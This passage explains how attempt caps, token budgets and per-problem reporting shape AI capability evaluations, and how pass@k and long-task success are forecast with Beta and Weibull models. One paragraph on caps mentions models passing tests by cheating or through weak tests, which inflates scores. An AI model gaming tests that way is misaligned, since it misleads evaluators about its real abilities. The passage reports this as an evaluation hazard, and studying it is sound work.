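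### Reasons to keep a cap

The most obvious reason to cap attempts is cost. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks cost roughly $3,600 per model. Making 2,800 attempts at each task, enough to rule out success within a hundred attempts, would cost about $2 million.

Caps also make results comparable. AISI deliberately keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running trend because, without it, the best models succeed so often that the tasks can no longer measure their time horizon. The trend therefore describes models on a small budget and understates what they can do with a larger one.

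A small token budget can be more realistic than a large one. Someone asking whether an ordinary criminal could use a model for hacking may care more about what it can do with 2 million tokens than with 100 million. However, AISI points out that capabilities that are too expensive today become affordable as token prices fall, so a realistic cap soon goes out of date.

The cap could instead depend on the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes models that spend more because they take on larger tasks from models that spend more relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. A cap at a fixed share of the human cost would preserve this distinction. At $100 an hour, a person would cost $1,200 for a 12-hour task, which is enough for 120 attempts at $10 each. A single cap of 2.5 million tokens is generous for a task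 of a few minutes but may be far too low for a 12-hour task.

More attempts give a model more chances to pass by cheating or because a test is weak. Such passes can make an evaluation overstate the model's abilities, as The Decoder notes in a report on AISI's work. Evaluators therefore have good reason to inspect successes, especially late ones. A low cap reduces false successes but also removes genuine ones.

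### What a report should state

At a minimum, a report should give the number of attempts per problem and every limit on an attempt, including tokens, turns and time. It should also say how many answers the model could submit, whether it was told when an answer was wrong, and which answer counted. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests without feedback, scores on most benchmarks were lower when only the first or last submission counted than when any correct submission did.

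The share of attempts stopped by the cap shows how much a higher cap could raise the success rate. On TerminalBench with feedback, 65.8% of attempts succeeded and the cap stopped another 13.2%, so the success rate with unlimited tokens and the same rules would be between 65.8% and 79.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the range is only 68.7% to 69.0%, so a higher cap could add at most 0.3 percentage points unless the rule against repeated answers changed too.

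Results for each problem matter because different models can have the same average. If a model makes five attempts at each of 100 problems and 20% of the attempts succeed, it may have solved every problem once, or 20 problems all five times. More attempts would probably make each solution easy to obtain in the first case, but in the second, five more attempts at each of the other 80 problems would probably solve few of them. A table of successes and attempts for each problem lets readers calculate pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts.

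A curve of success against tokens is more useful than a score at one cap, and comparisons between models should use the same range of budgets. AISI wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. This check needs a lot of data. With five attempts at each of 12 FrontierMath problems, one extra success between half the cap and the full cap makes a curve count as still rising under the rule of one point per tenfold increase in tokens. AISI is also developing ways to predict performance at high budgets from runs at lower budgets.

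## Forecasting the gains from more attempts

An evaluator who has made 100 attempts at each problem can calculate pass@k only up to k = 100. Someone deciding whether to pay for 10,000 attempts, or worrying about an attacker who will make them, needs a forecast. The most common method is to plot the measured pass@k curve on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line through it. A newer method is to estimate the distribution of success rates across problems and use it to calculate pass@k for large k.

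### From a few attempts to a curve

Suppose a model makes three attempts at each of 1,000 problems. It never solves 342 of them, solves 150 once, 151 twice and 357 all three times. Three attempts reveal little about the success rate p of any one problem, but the four totals reveal a good deal about the spread. Under the Beta model of difficulty, the probability of s successes in b attempts is

C(b, s) · B(α + s, β + b − s) / B(α, β),

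where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). The forecaster multiplies these probabilities over all the problems and finds the α and β that make the product largest, here about 0.34 and 0.33. The forecast for the unsolved share after k attempts is then

B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

which gives 22.8% for k = 10, 10.4% for k = 100 and 2.2% for k = 10,000. The last figure stretches three attempts to 10,000, and it is only as good as the assumption that success rates follow a Beta distribution all the way down to zero.

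Schaeffer and colleagues used an earlier version of this approach. They sorted the measured success rates into bins and fitted a distribution to the number of problems in each bin. On synthetic data with a known exponent, the relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the pass@k curve.

### Why a straight line is fragile

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give four reasons to distrust the straight-line method.

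The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so a lucky success raises many of them together, and a neat line is weaker evidence of a power law than it looks. The points also differ greatly in precision, but ordinary least squares weights them equally. With 100 attempts at a problem where p = 0.01, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point for the estimate of pass@1 and 48 percentage points for the estimate of pass@100. Some sets of problems don't follow a power law at all, and others follow one only at values of k too large for a small budget to reach.

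The last of these can cause large errors. Suppose 90% of problems have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 1. The unsolved share is 53% after one attempt and 14% after ten. A straight line through these two points on log-log axes predicts 0.25% after 10,000 attempts, but the true share is 1.5%. The prediction is too low because the larger group mostly determines the early slope, while nearly all the problems still unsolved after 10,000 attempts belong to the smaller group.

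The regression that Kazdan and colleagues criticise can also predict pass rates above 100%, because it fits a line to the logarithm of pass@k itself. If pass@1 is 33% and pass@10 is 73%, it predicts about 160% at k = 100. The earlier formula, exp(−a·k^(−b)), can't exceed 100%, so it would have been a stronger competitor, though the four objections apply to it too.

### Fitting the counts directly

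Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the Beta model to the counts of successes and attempts, as in the example with 1,000 problems. This avoids the bins that Schaeffer and colleagues used, which tend to put too many problems near p = 0 and make the forecast too low.

They also change which problems get the attempts. The next attempt always goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far or, if several are tied, to the one among them with the fewest attempts. Until every problem has been solved once, this is the same order as in Reset-and-Discard. The reason is that easy problems hardly affect pass@k at large k. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues show that the ideal number of attempts at a problem is proportional to

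√(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)),

which is largest at p = 1/(2k). To forecast pass@1,000, the evaluator should therefore concentrate on problems with p around 0.0005 and spend almost nothing on those with p = 0.3. The fit still works when problems have different numbers of attempts, because each problem enters the calculation with its own count.

The tests used existing collections of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, covering competition maths, competitive programming and harmful prompts. Each method forecast pass@k from a small part of the attempts, and the researchers compared its forecast with the pass@k calculated from all of them. The new method had the lowest error for almost every combination of budget and k. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the other methods.

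A synthetic test separates the effects of the two changes. It had 64 problems, with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a total of 256 attempts from which to forecast pass@1,000. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points.

| Method | Equal attempts per problem | More attempts at hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beta model fitted to counts | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Distribution fitted to bins | 17 | 5 |

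The test suits the method because a uniform distribution is a Beta distribution with α = β = 1. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues found it hard to isolate the benefit of the new allocation. They expect little benefit when most problems are hard, because an equal division already gives most attempts to hard problems.

How attempts are allocated matters more when some problems are impossible. In another synthetic test, half the problems had p = 0.3 and half had p = 0, so pass@k could never exceed 50%. With equal attempts, the forecast was too high, because a problem that fails a few times could be either impossible or just hard. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved problems brought the forecast close to 50% much sooner. The researchers also tried a version of the model that allows a group of problems with p exactly zero.

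### Reading the exponent from successive rounds

Someone already using Reset-and-Discard can estimate the exponent from its results. Under the Beta model, the R_n problems that remain after n rounds have an average success rate of α/(α + β + n), so on average

R_n / (R_n − R_(n+1)) = n/α + (α + β)/α.

The left side is the number of problems tried in a round divided by the number solved. Its plot against n is a straight line with slope 1/α. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, the model solves a third of the problems in the first round, a fifth of the remaining problems in the second and a seventh of those still unsolved in the third. The ratios are 3, 5 and 7, so the slope is 2 and α is 0.5.

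Meir and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval and found α = 0.34 ± 0.01, which agrees with the 0.34 they measured from the end of the ordinary pass@k curve. The agreement is a good check on the algebra, but both figures come from the same stored attempts at 164 problems. The ±0.01 margin also depends on averaging over many reshuffles of those attempts. By the fifteenth round, where they stopped the fit, a single run would solve a problem only about every other round, and a round with no success makes the ratio infinite. They could not use the method for their two larger models, which solved nearly all the problems within a few rounds.

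### What an exponent costs

If the unsolved share falls like k^(−α), where k is the number of attempts, ten times as many attempts multiply the unsolved share by 10^(−α), and halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. The table includes α values of 0.34 for HumanEval and 0.12 for the coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, which Meir and colleagues estimated.

| Exponent α | Unsolved share left after 10 times the attempts | Attempts needed to halve it | Attempts needed to cut it to a tenth |
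|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 76% | 320 times | 200 million times |
| 0.34 | 46% | 7.7 times | 870 times |
| 0.5 | 32% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 10% | 2 times | 10 times |

Suppose that α is 0.34, an attempt costs one cent, and 104 out of 1,000 problems are still unsolved after 100 attempts each. If solved problems get no further attempts, solving the next 52 takes about 45,000 attempts in total and costs $8.60 per problem. The 26 after that cost about $66 each. Each further halving of the number of unsolved problems multiplies the cost per solved problem by 7.7. At α = 0.12, the first halving would take 32,000 attempts at each problem that remained unsolved.

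### Where extrapolation fails

These estimates assume that every problem is solvable. Suppose that half of the 10.4% of problems still unsolved at k = 100 have p = 0, perhaps because the reference answer is wrong. The unsolved share can then never fall below 5.2%. The table compares the Beta model from the start of this section with one in which 5.2% of problems are impossible and p for the rest follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.48 and β = 0.42.

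| Attempts (k) | All problems solvable | 5.2% impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| 10 | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| 100 | 10.4% | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.2% | 5.8% |

Up to k = 100, the two curves are never more than 2 points apart. On a benchmark of 164 problems, the choice of problems alone gives the unsolved share at k = 10 a standard error of about 3 points, so the curves are hard to tell apart from the data. Even 1,000 attempts per problem would leave about 8 problems unsolved in one case and 11 in the other. The difference is considerable for someone deciding whether to buy 10,000 attempts, because going from 1,000 to 10,000 solves more than half of the remaining problems if all are solvable, but only about a sixth if some are impossible.

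Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per problem don't in general determine pass@k for any k above n, however many problems there are. For a problem with success rate p per attempt, the probability of each possible count of successes is a polynomial in p of degree n. The counts therefore determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n across problems, but pass@k also depends on the averages of higher powers.

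Two sets of problems can have the same distribution of results over three attempts but differ after 100. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, three attempts at a problem give 0, 1, 2 or 3 successes with probability 25% each. The probabilities are the same if half the problems have a success rate of 21.1% and the other half have a success rate of 78.9%. After 100 attempts, about 1% of problems in the first set remain unsolved, compared with practically none in the second.

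Singh and Singh calculated how much this matters for Brown and colleagues' data. They took the success rates measured over 10,000 attempts and supposed that an evaluator had made 16 or 64 attempts at each of an unlimited number of such problems. They then found every value for the share of problems unsolved at k = 1,000 that would fit the results.

| Problems and model | Possible range from 16 attempts | Possible range from 64 attempts | Measured |
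|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% | 6.7% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% | 3.1% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 50% to 78% | 71% | 71% |

The narrow ranges from 64 attempts are encouraging, but they don't include the noise from using only about 100 problems. For Llama-3-8B on MATH with 16 attempts per problem, a conservative 95% interval that includes this noise typically runs from nearly zero to 42%.

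A Beta model gives a single forecast even when the data are consistent with many. When fitted to 64 attempts, it overestimated the unsolved share at k = 1,000 by 33% and 43% for the two MATH cases and by 6% for CodeContests. For GSM8K, its forecast was about 200 times too low. One of the 127 problems had a success rate of 0.13% while all the others were above 20%, and a smooth curve fitted to the others assigns almost no probability to a rate that low. The resulting error in pass@1,000 is only 0.2 percentage points, so it would barely affect the mean squared error that Kazdan and colleagues report. The error matters when the evaluator is looking for the exception, such as the single harmful request that a model refuses 999 times out of 1,000.

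### Long tasks and the hazard of failure

Researchers also debate how success declines as tasks get longer. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs, then fits a curve to each model's success rate at different lengths. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. If so, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the success rate. This would make sense if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

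In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, in which an agent completes a task of length t with probability

exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

The scale λ sets how long the tasks can be, and the shape κ determines how the hazard of failure changes during a task. The hazard is constant, as in Ord's model, when κ is 1, and falls over time when κ is lower. The fitted κ was below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that a falling hazard was probably a better description than his constant one.

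The Weibull curve fits better than a constant hazard, but no better than the logistic curve that METR uses. Hamilton found that the Weibull fit seven models better and the logistic fit seven others better. METR (2026) tested a range of curves by predicting results on tasks left out of the fit, and several did about equally well. Even so, the estimated length of task that Claude Opus 4.6 completes half the time varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable curves. The curves differ far more at high reliability. Ord notes that the task length completed 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic.

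The shape also greatly affects the value of retrying a long task. The table gives the average number of attempts per success, assuming all tasks of the same length are equally hard. Lengths are in multiples of the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Shape 0.9 | Shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
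| The horizon | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times the horizon | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| 16 times the horizon | 66,000 | 4,500 | 39 |

Retrying a task far beyond the horizon is hopeless if the hazard is constant, but with a shape of 0.6 it can work, though it takes many attempts. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, however, so calculating from their average success rate overstates the gain from retrying, as it does with pass@k.

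METR's data suggest that tasks differ greatly in difficulty. METR typically runs a model eight times on each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which 83% of these sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% predicted for independent runs.

Mixed difficulty can also make the hazard appear to fall. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but half the tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 4 hours. The agent completes 45% of one-hour tasks. A constant hazard for the whole set would imply 20% at two hours and 4% at four hours, but the agent actually completes 36% and 25%, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that the curves for a whole set of tasks cannot rule out a hazard that rises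 within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task provide a better test. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task that is equally hard per minute. The curve showing how often both runs succeed is then the single-run curve with every task length divided by a factor of 2. The factor would be above 2 if the hazard fell over the course of a task and below 2 if it rose. In METR's data, the median factor for the leading models was about 1.3 in one release and 1.4 in a newer one, and no model's 95% interval lay entirely above 2.

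The runs therefore provide no evidence that the hazard falls within a task. They provide some evidence that it rises, but this largely disappears from the newer release when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Inferring a rise also requires treating a long task as a continuation of a short one, although difficulty may grow faster with task length for an AI than for a person. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which measures agents step by step, also reports a failure hazard that rises during a run.

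When to restart depends on the hazard of success, not on any of these hazards of failure. The hazard of failure is the chance that an agent makes a fatal mistake in the next minute of the task, given that it has made none so far. When it falls, an attempt that is still on track becomes safer and is worth continuing, but a falling hazard of success is a reason to abandon a long attempt.

Suppose an agent is halfway through a task four times as long as its 50% horizon and has made no fatal mistake. With a constant failure hazard, it has a 25% chance of finishing, while a fresh attempt has a 6% chance. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, the chances are 58% and 20%. Continuing is better in both cases, but only because we assumed that the work so far was sound. An agent that has made a fatal mistake often carries on working, and METR's curves don't show how to recognise such a mistake.

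### New models and cheaper attempts

A forecast of pass@k applies to one model at a time, and the exponent can change with the next. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted results on HumanEval with the formula

log(−log pass@k) = log A + a·log C + b·log k + d·log C·log k,

where C is the amount of computing used in training. The slope against log k is b + d·log C, so it depends on the size of the training run, and in the data it became steeper with more training. Reasoning training can have the opposite effect, as earlier examples showed, so the exponent of an old model is a poor guide to that of a new one.

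If the price per attempt falls to a tenth, a budget that bought 100 attempts buys 1,000. At α = 0.34, the unsolved share then falls to 46% of its previous value with no change in the model.

For long tasks, a better model can help far more than extra attempts. A 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that the length of task models can complete was growing about tenfold a year, but predicted that slower growth would return in 2026 or 2027. With a constant hazard, a task 16 times as long as the 50% horizon takes about 66,000 attempts per success. After one year of tenfold growth, the same task is only 1.6 times the horizon and takes about 3 attempts. With a shape of 0.6, the number of attempts falls from 39 to 2.5. Current tasks can't test such a forecast very far ahead, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.
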